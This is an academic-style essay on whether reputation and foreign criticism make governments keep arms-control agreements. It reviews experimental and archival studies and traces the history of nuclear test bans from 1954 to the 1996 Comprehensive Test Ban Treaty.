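Two experiments tested whether reputations attach to countries or to leaders. In the first, from Renshon, Dafoe and Huth's *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, 1,804 Americans read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries. The descriptions varied in whether one country had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether its current leader had been in charge then, and whether that leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little. Participants then estimated how likely that country was to stand firm this time.

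On average, participants put the chance that the country would stand firm at 80% if it had done so before and 35% if it had backed down. Where the leader had complete control, the country's record shifted estimates by 51 percentage points if the same leader had been in charge and by 28 points if a predecessor had, so about half of the effect remained after a change of leader. A second experiment, about a more detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, gave similar results, although the share that depended on the leader was smaller.

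These results make it less likely that a new government can start with a clean reputation. But they do not remove Brewster's other worry and may strengthen it, because a leader can damage a reputation that stays with the country and then leave office. Renshon and colleagues also found that the part of a reputation attached to the leader grew with the leader's influence. They expect this part to be larger in national security than in monetary policy, because democratic leaders have more discretion over security. A new government may therefore find it easier than usual to disown an old breach of an arms agreement.

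However, the experiments measured a reputation for resolve, which is different from a reputation for keeping promises, because a country that backs down in a crisis has not broken a promise. Nobody has shown that a record of breaking treaties passes from one leader to the next in the same proportions. Brewster's objection about short time horizons still holds because it doesn't depend on those proportions. The objection is weakest where a ruling party expects to outlast its leader, or where officials who will keep their jobs after the election have a say in the decision.

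### Agreements that require little

The sceptics also have to explain why governments keep most of their agreements. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested that governments mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it moves governments far from what they would otherwise do. The deeper the agreement, the more a government can gain by cheating, and the heavier the penalty needed to prevent it.

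Suppose the expected loss from cheating is $4.9 billion, as in the example with a quarter of cooperation at stake. If governments sign only agreements that they could gain at most $4 billion by breaking, they will all comply. Reputation is still too weak to protect any agreement that a government could gain more than $4.9 billion by breaking, but an observer who sees the perfect record may conclude that it is powerful.

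Some arms agreements fit this description well, such as the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which prohibits governments from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where none had put any. Others, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, do not. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in less than four years. But each side had inspectors in the other's facilities and could have resumed building missiles if the other had cheated. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would predict such strong enforcement in a deep agreement.

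Refuting this view would require finding agreements that governments kept even though they demanded a large sacrifice and nobody enforced them. Until enough of these are found, high rates of compliance do not prove that opinion works. The objection does not show that reputation has no effect, because even a small penalty can deter a government that has little to gain from breaking an agreement. The same agreement may also require nothing of one government and a great deal of another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty changed nothing for Iceland, but it required Sweden to give up the option of building a bomb after years of studying how to do so.

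### Whether treaties change governments or only sort them

Beth Simmons took one side in the best-known dispute about her distinction between screening and constraint. The dispute concerned international payments, but sceptics apply the same reasoning to weapons. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a legal duty not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. In a 2000 article, Simmons found that governments that accepted the duty were less likely to restrict these payments afterwards, and she attributed this partly to their concern for reputation.

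Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the Fund encouraged governments to accept the duty only once they were ready to meet it. Governments that accepted it therefore already differed from those that did not, in ways that statistics on trade and growth might not capture.

Comparing members with non-members can greatly overstate a duty's effect on compliance. In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, 60 would keep payments open and 40 would not, whether or not they accepted the duty. Fifty of the 60 accept it, and so do five of the 40. Fifty of the 55 members then comply, or 91%, compared with ten of the 45 non-members, or 22%. The duty appears to raise compliance by 69 percentage points, although it has not changed what any government does.

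Von Stein used a statistical model that tries to account for these hidden differences, and most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They thought von Stein's model relied too much on assumptions nobody could check, so they compared members with non-members that had looked similar before the members joined, and the effect reappeared. But this method can match governments only on what researchers can observe, such as income or past restrictions. Von Stein's point was about things they can't observe, such as a finance minister's intentions, and neither side has fully answered the other.

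The closest equivalent for weapons is Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits all but five of its members not to acquire nuclear weapons, but sceptics say the countries that joined did not want them anyway. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to measure each government's willingness to make such commitments from its record of joining treaties. After accounting for this, they found that members were still less likely than comparable non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

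This is good evidence against the strong claim that security treaties only sort governments. It is weaker evidence that world opinion makes them comply, because members also accept inspections, gain easier access to civilian nuclear technology, and in some cases live under American protection that they might lose by building a bomb. Any of these could restrain a government that does not care about its reputation.

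Another, simpler possibility is that each government has a threshold for how much others must comply before it will comply itself. Kaplow explored this in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, using data on violations of the same non-proliferation rules. On this account, a government starts with a guess about others' compliance, based partly on how good the inspections are, and revises it depending on whether violations are discovered. One government might keep its promise as long as it believes that nine in ten others are keeping theirs, but start a secret programme if its estimate drops to seven in ten.

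Kaplow found strong support for this pattern. It would allow a treaty to restrain governments that don't care what others think of them, since each would worry only about being the one left without a bomb. This explanation is hard to separate from concern for reputation, though. One more violation attracts less blame when many governments are cheating, so governments concerned about their reputation would also cheat more after others had. A better test would be to look at governments with no rivals to fear, which have little reason to react to other countries' bombs but may still care about their reputation.

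### Inspections that help an attacker

These objections all concern existing agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals make so few, when limiting their weapons together could save them a great deal of money. They argue that the monitoring an agreement needs can also make a state easier to attack. Inspectors who can tell whether a government is hiding missiles may also learn where it keeps the permitted ones, how well it guards them, and which roads its leaders use.

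Two rivals can therefore reach a deal only if some level of monitoring is good enough to catch cheating but reveals too little to help an attacker. In the worked example, when most partners react to a breach and all cooperation is at stake, the government complies only if inspectors would catch a breach at least 46% of the time. If inspections that thorough would also expose its forces, the government will refuse to sign, however much it values its reputation.

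Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had reason to fear that inspectors would help the United States find and kill its leaders. In 1999, American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but it kept obstructing the inspectors, and many foreign governments took this as a sign that it still had the weapons. Iraq therefore gained a reputation for cheating, though its obstruction may have had as much to do with fear of attack as with hiding weapons.

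This objection seems the hardest to answer, because foreign criticism can do little about a government's fear of being attacked and may add to it. But it applies to some weapons more than others. Seismometers in other countries can detect all but the smallest underground nuclear tests, and satellites can count missile silos without anyone entering the country. New START, which lapsed in February 2026 and was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Both countries could accept this because they kept missiles on submarines at sea, which inspecting a land base would not help anyone find. A government with a few dozen warheads hidden in tunnels would take a much bigger risk by admitting inspectors.

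## The view that foreign criticism backfires, and what experiments show

### Criticism heard as an insult

The sceptics think foreign criticism is too weak to influence governments on security. Other scholars think it can be powerful but often pushes governments in the wrong direction. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, came to this view while working for a human rights organization that focused on women in Muslim-majority countries. She found that criticism from abroad often provoked resistance there and made abuses worse (Lee 2023, *Q&A*).

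Terman, like Johnston, starts from the desire for standing, but her leaders want the esteem of their own citizens, whereas his diplomats wanted that of other diplomats. Many citizens hear foreign condemnation as an attempt to lower their country's rank, and a leader can encourage this by calling the criticism an attack on the nation's identity or sovereignty. Changing course then looks like surrender, and the leader may "double down on violations", a phrase of Terman's that Tingley and Tomz quote in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*.

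Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that people humiliated by outsiders tend to get angry rather than ashamed, and that politicians who benefit from the criticized practice can use this anger to defend it. Even people who dislike the practice may join in defending it. An article in the Australian magazine Inside Story points out that someone can be critical of their own group in private and still object when the criticism is made public.

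Suppose a defence minister wants to keep cluster bombs, and most voters have never thought about them. If a former colonial power calls the country barbaric for having them, the minister can respond by defending the country, which is much easier than defending the bombs.

On this view, the effect of criticism depends heavily on who makes it. Terman and Erik Voeten studied the United Nations reviews in which governments comment on one another's human rights records. Governments went easier on their strategic partners, but partners accepted their criticism more often. So the governments whose criticism is most likely to be accepted are also the most reluctant to offer it. Rivals have less reason to hold back, and some reason to continue even when criticism backfires. *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?* argues that a government that condemns abuses abroad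 looks better to its own voters, whether or not the target changes anything.

Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found evidence of backfire in China. State media there have often reported foreign criticism of the country's human rights record, especially when it came from the United States. His surveys suggest that hearing such criticism can make Chinese citizens more supportive of that record. This is good evidence that backfire happens, but it doesn't show how common it is. Unlike governments without control of the press, the Communist Party can decide which criticism people hear, and it has good reason to publicize criticism that will annoy them and suppress criticism that might persuade them.

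Criticism that merely failed is also easy to mistake for criticism that backfired, since a government that keeps building a weapon after foreigners condemn it may have ignored them. Researchers can rarely tell from historical cases whether criticism made a government more determined, because critics tend to single out governments that are already behaving badly and might have got worse anyway. For example, India rejected the nuclear test ban in 1996 after heavy foreign pressure, but it also had its own reasons to keep the option of testing.

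### Publicity that makes cheating look common

Criticism can also weaken an agreement without offending anyone. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) asked how other countries react when they learn that one has broken the rules. They may conclude that cheating is more common than they had thought, and that they would face less disapproval for cheating too. Similarly, economists and sociologists have found that people who learn how many others evade tax become more likely to evade it themselves. A country may also arm itself after learning that its neighbour is about to become dangerous.

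Carnegie and Carson's model has three governments: a violator, a neighbour and an enforcer. The enforcer can see whether the violator is cheating, but the neighbour can't. If the enforcer has enough leverage to make the violator stop, it publicizes the breach, the violator gives up, and the neighbour has nothing to fear. If the enforcer lacks that leverage, it hides the breach when the news would lead the neighbour to cheat as well. When the neighbour would keep to the rules anyway, the enforcer publicizes the breach, because hiding it has drawbacks, such as embarrassment if it comes out later.

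Hiding a violation works only if the neighbour is not too suspicious. Suppose that keeping to a ban on nuclear weapons is worth 5 units to the neighbour. Building its own bomb is worth 2 if the violator has none, but 11 if the violator has one, because the neighbour would then need it for defence. By keeping to the ban, the neighbour gains 3 if the violator is unarmed and loses 6 if it is armed. It will therefore comply as long as it puts the chance that the violator has a bomb below one in three. If the enforcer announces the violation, the neighbour becomes certain and starts building. If the enforcer stays quiet, the neighbour may put the chance at 20% and keep to the ban.

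But the neighbour also knows that enforcers sometimes hide breaches. If it therefore puts the chance at 40%, it will arm itself against a country that may have no bomb. Carnegie and Carson accept that concealment can weaken an agreement over time. They suggest this may be partly why governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency stronger inspection powers after 1990, since an international body is less free than a single government to keep a discovery secret.

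They tested the model with declassified American documents on thirteen secret nuclear programmes. The United States hid what it knew about five of them: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each of these cases, officials doubted they could stop the programme and feared that other countries would follow. In six of the other eight cases, officials expected to be able to stop the programme. In the remaining two, Brazil and Argentina, they did not expect to stop it but saw little risk of a wider arms race there.

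Israel is the clearest example. By 1969 American officials had concluded that it had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They worried that Arab governments would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries able to build a bomb would be less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one.

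The documents are strong evidence of what American officials feared, but weaker evidence that the officials were right. After *The New York Times* reported on Israel's weapons in 1970, neither Japan nor Sweden, two of the countries the officials had worried about, built a bomb. This is not a full test, because Israel had still confirmed nothing. Other motives for secrecy are hard to rule out. Carnegie and Carson point out that India and Iraq were not American allies, but the United States was helping Iraq in its war against Iran during the 1980s and did not want to embarrass it.

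These cases have two further weaknesses as evidence about shaming. First, of the five countries whose programmes the United States hid, only Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, so the other four were not breaking a promise. Carnegie and Carson include them because Washington expected every country to respect the ban. Second, Carnegie and Carson count private warnings to other governments as publicity. When the United States discovered South Korea's programme in 1975, it avoided openly criticising an ally. It consulted the countries that might supply nuclear equipment, leaked the story to newspapers, and threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976, but the threat to its aid probably mattered much more than embarrassment.

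Brazil looks more like the backfire that Terman describes. American pressure angered Brazil and Argentina so much that they put aside their differences and cooperated on nuclear technology. But that cooperation may have made each government less afraid of the other's programme, and so reduced the risk of an arms race.

### Criticism of a half-kept promise

Experiments avoid the problem that critics choose their targets, because researchers decide at random which respondents read about foreign criticism. Tingley and Tomz did this with the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which each country announces what it will do about its emissions and faces no legal or economic penalty for falling short.

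In a 2018 experiment, 2,884 American adults read about a future in which the United States promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. Depending on the version they read, the government then passed no new laws, laws that would cut emissions by 5%, or laws that would cut them by the full 25%. Half of the respondents also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. All respondents then said whether they approved of what the government had done.

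| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a large difference only when the government had partly kept its promise. Few Americans approved of doing nothing, so foreign criticism could hardly lower approval further, and most were happy with a government that had kept its promise in full. A 5% cut left more room for doubt, and criticism drew attention to the unkept part of the promise. Criticism also made full compliance more attractive politically. A government that went from a 5% cut to the full 25% would gain nine points of approval without foreign criticism, but about 30 if foreigners criticized only the smaller cut.

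In a second experiment, 1,160 people read that the government had admitted its critics were right, apologized and promised to do more. Criticism of the 5% cut then lowered approval by only 8 points instead of 22. Governments may therefore respond to criticism by apologizing rather than complying, since an apology is much easier than a 20-point cut in emissions. Tingley and Tomz do not know how long voters would go on accepting apologies if nothing else changed.

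Defiance worked less well. Another 1,214 people read that the government had told other countries not to meddle and accused them of trying to hurt or control the United States. Terman expects leaders to respond in roughly this way, but approval still fell by 16 points. Defiance reduced the damage from the criticism among Republicans and Independents but increased it among Democrats. A president who needs only Republican votes might therefore choose defiance, even though it does little to win over the country as a whole.

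In January 2021 a fourth experiment, with 2,878 people, varied who criticized a 5% cut. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points in every version, and criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries. This differs from what Terman and Voeten found on human rights, perhaps because people do not see a complaint about carbon as a hostile act.

It is unclear how much of this applies to weapons. Governments can partly keep some arms commitments. A government may miss its deadline for destroying landmines or report only some of its arms exports, and foreign criticism might then affect its voters in much the same way. Other commitments are either kept or broken, and a secret warhead programme can't be criticized until it is discovered.

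Unlike carbon emissions, weapons also involve enemies, so a government that keeps a banned weapon can say that its rival has one too. If that rival is among the critics, voters are more likely to believe that foreigners want to weaken the country. Tingley and Tomz caution that shaming may work differently on other issues, and that its effect may depend on whether the critics' demands threaten a country's sovereignty. Their finding that criticism mainly moves people with mixed feelings seems more likely than the 22-point drop to apply to arms.

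### Praise from abroad and arguments from home

In *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?*, Egel (2025) asked Americans whether their country should join an imaginary agreement to ban explosive weapons, after exposing some of them to praise from other countries and others to shaming. Shaming did not raise support, while praise raised it by roughly 0.3 points on a five-point scale, as if three people in ten had moved up one step.

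This supports the view that shaming is a poor tool but does not show that it backfires. It also doesn't contradict the climate result, since the people in Egel's survey were considering a treaty their country had not joined. Their government had not broken a promise, so critics had less to accuse it of. The two studies also differ in subject, and weapons may be harder to shame people about. Praise has a limit too, because foreigners can hardly praise a government for breaking an agreement.

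Foreign critics also have to compete with what a government tells its own citizens. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from having nuclear weapons. The US government opposes it, although most Americans like the idea of disarmament. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) showed some of their 1,219 American respondents the government's arguments against the treaty and told others what various social groups thought of it.

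Both kinds of message could increase opposition. The government's own arguments did so most effectively, especially when they concerned security or flaws in the treaty. But none of the messages had much effect on how people felt about nuclear weapons. A government that wants to stay out of a ban therefore only has to persuade its citizens that the particular treaty is a bad way to get rid of the weapon, which is much easier than persuading them that the weapon is good.

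Governments can also defend themselves after a breach. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans about violations of the rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. The government might accept the rules and promise to do better, blame somebody else, or attack the rules as illegitimate or bad for the country. Every kind of defence won back some of the lost support but not all of it, and each appealed to different voters.

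This may explain why leaders sometimes draw attention to accusations they could have ignored. When a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court asked in 2017 to investigate alleged American war crimes in Afghanistan, the Trump administration publicly denounced the court and later imposed sanctions on its officials. Morse and Pratt think the administration used the dispute to show its supporters that it protected Americans. Terman would expect this behaviour from a leader whose supporters resent foreign judgement.

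A government's response to criticism may satisfy its own voters without satisfying people abroad. In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2025), Morse and Pratt asked Americans about a foreign government accused of military aggression or human rights abuses. Respondents became less willing to punish the government when it denied the accusation or pleaded special circumstances. Attacking the law itself had no significant effect. A reply from an international organization cancelled the effect of a denial, but only part of the effect of pleading special circumstances.

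Morse and Pratt explain that support for punishment depends on how certain people are of the facts and how much the facts outrage them. An international organization can supply facts, but it has more trouble influencing how outraged people are. This is a problem for arms control, where governments usually excuse violations as self-defence. Inspectors who find a hidden missile can disprove a government's claim that it had none, but they can't as easily disprove its claim that a neighbour was about to attack.

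### The promise or the policy

Some people who object to a broken agreement may really be objecting to the policy that broke it. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, tried to separate the two objections in an experiment about trade. People who already favoured or opposed free trade reacted little to the news that their leader had broken a trade agreement, and only those with no opinion on trade minded the broken promise.

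This fits the climate results quite well, since in both cases only people without a settled view could be swayed. It also suggests that breaking an arms agreement might hurt a government more than breaking a trade agreement. Few voters have an opinion on how many missile launchers their country should have, so they may have only the broken promise to judge by. But they would soon form an opinion if a rival threatened them or if the parties took opposite sides, and the promise would then matter less.

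People without a view on the policy may still worry about what foreigners will think. *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) compared this worry with what foreigners actually thought. In the experiment's scenario, South Korea had promised the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some respondents read that it had kept the promise, and others read that it had tortured captured North Korean agents. Americans then judged whether South Korea would keep a new agreement, and South Koreans guessed what Americans would think.

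The torture made Americans less confident that South Korea would keep a similar agreement, such as one to protect historical monuments in wartime, but had less effect on their confidence about less related subjects. South Koreans expected the damage to their country's reputation to spread much further than it did. The American answers support Downs and Jones's argument that a breach in one field need not damage a country's reputation in others. The South Korean answers suggest that reputation could still encourage compliance, because citizens who exaggerate the damage will press their government harder than the real damage would justify. But South Korea depends on the United States for its defence, and citizens of a less dependent country might worry less.

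### What officials do with the same information

In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor surveyed 95 people closer to treaty negotiations than the general public, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators, civil servants, business executives and staff of campaign groups. They had an average of 22 years' experience. Each considered a trade agreement. In one version, an independent body would promptly take away some of the benefits from any country that broke the rules. The other version had no formal punishment.

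The respondents said how likely they were to sign. They then learned that the United States had a 50% chance of being unable to meet its obligations, and that failing to meet them could damage its credibility. The number who put their chance of signing above 60% fell from 61 of the 95 to 36, and the average answer fell by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Formal punishment added about three percentage points to the fall, which could easily be due to chance.

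These people were evidently reluctant to make a promise their country might break, even when nobody would formally punish the breach. Patience also seems to have mattered. Respondents made twenty choices between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty, and those more willing to wait were also more put off by the risk of a breach. Guzman's theory predicts this, because a reputation is worth more to someone who cares about the future. But Hafner-Burton and colleagues could not assign patience at random, so something else about patient people may explain the difference.

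A more serious limitation is that everyone who heard about the risk also read the reminder about credibility, so we can't tell how much of their reluctance came from concern for reputation. Some may have feared informal retaliation or thought it wrong to promise something they couldn't deliver. The experiment was also about signing an agreement, and officials who avoid promises they can't keep will produce the selection effect that von Stein described.

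Morse and Pratt's 2025 study included a later test on foreign-policy professionals from around the world, recruited through LinkedIn. Despite their experience, they responded to a government's excuses in much the same way as the American public. Diplomatic officials from richer, mostly Western countries also seemed to react differently from those in the developing world. If so, an accused government could choose an excuse that works on one group and make it harder for the two to act together.

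The officials in both studies had nothing at stake, so neither study shows how a defence minister responds when foreigners condemn a weapon that the minister's generals want to keep.

### From survey answers to decisions

Criticism is most likely to persuade citizens when their government has only partly kept a promise and they have no firm view of their own. It is more likely to make them resist when it comes from a rival, or when their leader controls the news or depends on nationalist voters. Where people have already made up their minds, it may have no effect. Companies can't appeal to national pride in the same way, so pressure on them would have to backfire for other reasons.

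None of the American experiments found that foreign criticism made the public as a whole less willing to comply. This counts against the strongest form of the backfire view, but Americans may be the wrong people to test it on, because citizens of the world's most powerful country probably find foreign criticism less threatening than citizens of a former colony do. The Chinese evidence is a reason to expect different results elsewhere.

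A large effect in a survey may put very little electoral pressure on a government. Tingley and Tomz's experiment told everyone in the relevant group about the criticism. If only a quarter of real voters heard about it, and one in twenty of those who changed their minds also changed their vote, the 22-point fall in approval would move about 0.3% of the vote (0.22 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003). These shares are guesses, but a government that believed in its weapon would be very unlikely to give it up over so small a loss. Polls in which majorities oppose autonomous weapons have the same problem, since they do not measure how many people would vote on the issue.

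Governments can also respond to criticism in ways that surveys don't measure. *Deflective Cooperation* examines the creation of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose mine protocol China later accepted. Governments faced social pressure to regulate these weapons but disagreed about whether they should. The paper argues that governments in this situation may knowingly create an arrangement that is badly designed for its stated purpose, because it lets them save face. An experiment that measures only whether people support compliance would miss this response, which may be one of the more common results of criticism.

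Surveys can also miss successful pressure. South Korea was a dictatorship when it suspended its nuclear programme in 1976, and much of the American pressure was private. Its government had to worry about losing American aid and protection, whatever the public thought.

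## Has world opinion restrained nuclear testing and nuclear arsenals?

Nuclear testing is one of the better cases for studying the influence of world opinion. Large explosions are hard to hide, and foreign governments and publics have demanded an end to them since 1954. Historians can now read what some leaders said in private as they decided whether to stop. Stopping is also a sacrifice, because weapons designers can't fully trust a new warhead they have never exploded.

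### Fallout and the pause of 1958

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, which made 23 fishermen ill and killed one of them. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a ban on testing. *The Status of Norms Against Nuclear Testing* (Bunn, 1999) traces the norm against testing to that explosion. Over the next few years tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against the bomb, thousands of scientists petitioned the United Nations, and parents in many countries worried about radioactive strontium in their children's milk.

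American voters did not force their government to stop nuclear testing. In the 1956 election Adlai Stevenson proposed to stop testing hydrogen bombs and lost to President Eisenhower by a landslide. Yet in August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped, and none of them tested again for almost three years.

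The American archives suggest that foreign opinion was a major reason for it. That August, according to the official notes of a White House meeting, Eisenhower told the physicist Edward Teller and other weapons officials that thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but in many ways less powerful than world opinion in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had been looking since the spring for a gesture that would impress people abroad. Eisenhower's remark is strong evidence that governments protect their standing, because he made it in private to people who wanted to go on testing.

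But Eisenhower also had a military reason to stop, because his scientific advisers had concluded that spring that a halt would leave the United States ahead. All three governments also tested heavily before they stopped. The United States exploded more than 70 devices in 1958, a record at the time, and the Soviet Union had announced a halt in March, just after finishing a series. Britain agreed to stop only after Congress changed American law to let British designers see American designs. Opinion seems to have helped persuade Eisenhower to stop, but the timing depended largely on the weapons programmes.

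### The Soviet resumption and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his parliament that whoever first broke the pause in nuclear testing would be covered in shame. His government broke it on 1 September 1961, the same day that twenty-five non-aligned governments, those outside both Cold War alliances, opened a conference in Belgrade.

In July, Khrushchev told weapons scientists that testing would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he passed Khrushchev a note warning that this would endanger the test-ban talks and help the Americans. Khrushchev replied in front of everyone that Sakharov should leave politics to politicians, and that a leader who listened to people like him would be a jellyfish. Berlin was in crisis that summer, and Khrushchev wanted to negotiate from strength. His designers also had three years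 of untested ideas. France, an American ally that had never joined the pause, had begun testing in 1960, which gave him an excuse.

On 27 October 1961 the United Nations General Assembly voted 87 to 11 to appeal to the Soviet Union not to explode a planned 50-megaton bomb. The Soviet Union exploded it three days later. The non-aligned governments that met at Belgrade in September had called for an end to testing without condemning the Soviet Union by name, which irritated President Kennedy. The most visible penalty for Soviet testing came from the United States, which resumed underground tests within two weeks of the Soviet Union's return to testing in September and atmospheric tests the following April.

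The Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961 strongly supports those who doubt that world opinion restrains states. Khrushchev predicted that breaking the testing moratorium would bring disgrace, and the new tests included the largest nuclear explosion in history. He went ahead because he cared more about gaining weapons and appearing strong. The American return to testing did hurt him, because American weapons designers also gained from new tests.

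Less than two years later Khrushchev signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He had refused much the same treaty when the United States and Britain offered it in August 1962. People around the world were demanding an end to fallout in both years, so world opinion alone can't explain why he changed his mind. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both him and Kennedy, his quarrel with China had worsened, and both sides had finished enormous test series. Kennedy also wanted to slow the Chinese bomb programme and told his envoy in Moscow to sound Khrushchev out about it.

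The three governments still could not agree on inspections. Johnson (1996), in *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*, writes that they gave up on an intrusive system and relied on their own means of detection, helped by the recent arrival of satellites. They therefore banned only the tests that each could detect from a distance, and underground tests remained legal. The United States and the Soviet Union each exploded more devices after the treaty than before it.

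So most of the protesters got what they wanted, clean air and milk, and the weapons designers kept nearly everything they needed. This looks like the kind of agreement that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described, which governments keep because it requires little change from them. Without the protests, though, it is hard to see why two governments in an arms race would have moved their tests underground, where each test took longer to prepare.

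France did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. The following year the French government announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court then ruled that France was legally bound by the announcement because its leaders had made it publicly and intended to be bound by it. Voluntary promises rarely become legal duties in this way. France kept its promise, although by then it had learned to test underground.

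### Bargaining over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1992 four of the five established nuclear powers had again stopped testing, mostly because of domestic pressure. In Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out most of its tests, a local protest movement forced the authorities to cancel many of the tests planned for 1989. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) credits public mobilization with halting testing there. In the United States, Congress imposed a halt on a reluctant President Bush. Britain was developing a warhead and wanted to continue testing, but it tested in Nevada and needed American permission.

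Foreign governments meanwhile had leverage over the nuclear powers, which wanted to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently and needed other members' votes. Most of the world had joined the treaty on the understanding that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament, and it would expire in 1995 without an extension. At a review conference in 1990, a group of non-aligned states led by Mexico had already refused to endorse the final declaration because the nuclear powers would not set a timetable for a full test ban.

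Johnson, who followed the negotiations in Geneva, shows how the United States, France and Britain timed their concessions on the test ban to win votes for extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 1995 the United States dropped its demand for a right to leave the test ban after ten years. In April, just as the conference on extending the treaty began, France and Britain dropped their demand to keep testing warheads for safety and reliability. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely in May.

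China exploded a bomb less than three days later. The new French president, Jacques Chirac, soon announced up to eight tests, and the Pentagon revived its proposal to allow explosions of up to 500 tons. One ambassador remarked that the conference seemed to have been the prime deterrent to testing. The nuclear powers' restraint weakened as soon as the vote was over, which suggests that they had held back mostly because other governments could withhold their votes. Many non-aligned delegates had suspected this, so they had wanted the test ban finished before the vote.

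Still, the negotiations survived, and the treaty came out stricter than most of the nuclear powers had wanted. They had disagreed about how small an explosion had to be for the treaty to allow it. The United States proposed to allow anything below 1.8 kilograms, Britain 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 200 to 300 tons. In August 1995 the American and French governments accepted a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and Britain followed in September. By then nobody could threaten to vote down the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so this concession fits the standing view better than the earlier concessions do. The Americans also gave up fairly little, because their scientific advisers had just concluded that very small tests would teach them little.

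### Why France and China stopped

France faced heavy criticism that summer. Australian consumers boycotted French wine, and protesters set fire to Tahiti's airport after the first test in September. Bunn records that the General Assembly strongly deplored all current testing. Ten of France's fourteen partners in the European Union voted for an early version of the resolution, and Chirac cancelled a summit with Italy in retaliation.

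Chirac stopped testing in January 1996, after six tests, and France signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) that September. When he announced the end of testing, he acknowledged the anxiety his decision to test had caused in France and abroad, but said the tests had given the country the means to keep its deterrent reliable. His government had said from the outset that it needed these last tests to prepare for computer simulations of explosions. He had promised up to eight tests, so he could easily present stopping at six as a concession.

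An invented example shows how both explanations could be true. Suppose the first test in a series of eight is worth 64 units to the government and each further test is worth half as much as the one before, so that the eighth is worth 0.5. A government that nobody criticizes will conduct all eight. If each test brings condemnation that does the government 1.5 units of harm, it will stop after six, because the seventh is worth only 1. Condemnation would have to be several times as harmful to stop the series after three. Outrage of the kind France faced could therefore have prevented two tests in the Pacific without coming close to preventing the first. Guzman's claim that reputation acts at the margin predicts this pattern, but a government that had collected enough data after six tests would also have stopped there.

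China announced its 44th nuclear test on 8 June 1996 and said it would conduct one more and then stop. It conducted that last test on 29 July and signed the CTBT in September. Johnston considers this one of his strongest cases of a state being influenced by a desire for esteem. The treaty made it much harder for China to design better warheads, and China had conducted only 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. He found no sign that anyone had paid China to join. Officials told him that support for the ban had become so widespread that China could not oppose it without damaging its image as a responsible power, especially among the developing countries it claimed to speak for.

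Japan was freezing grants over the tests at the time, but not its much larger loans, so aid is unlikely to have decided the matter. Russia's position, by comparison, shifted after direct pressure from the leading industrial democracies at a summit in Moscow in April 1996.

In Johnson's account, the Chinese government looks more calculating. She suspected that it had entered the talks hoping they would fail. China let France attract the criticism in 1995 while continuing to test about twice a year, and did not commit politically to a ban until early 1996. It then fought for a right to conduct "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for purposes such as digging canals, and gave this up with some ceremony in June. Johnson wondered whether China had only ever made the demand so that it could look flexible by dropping it, while resisting the inspections it really cared about.

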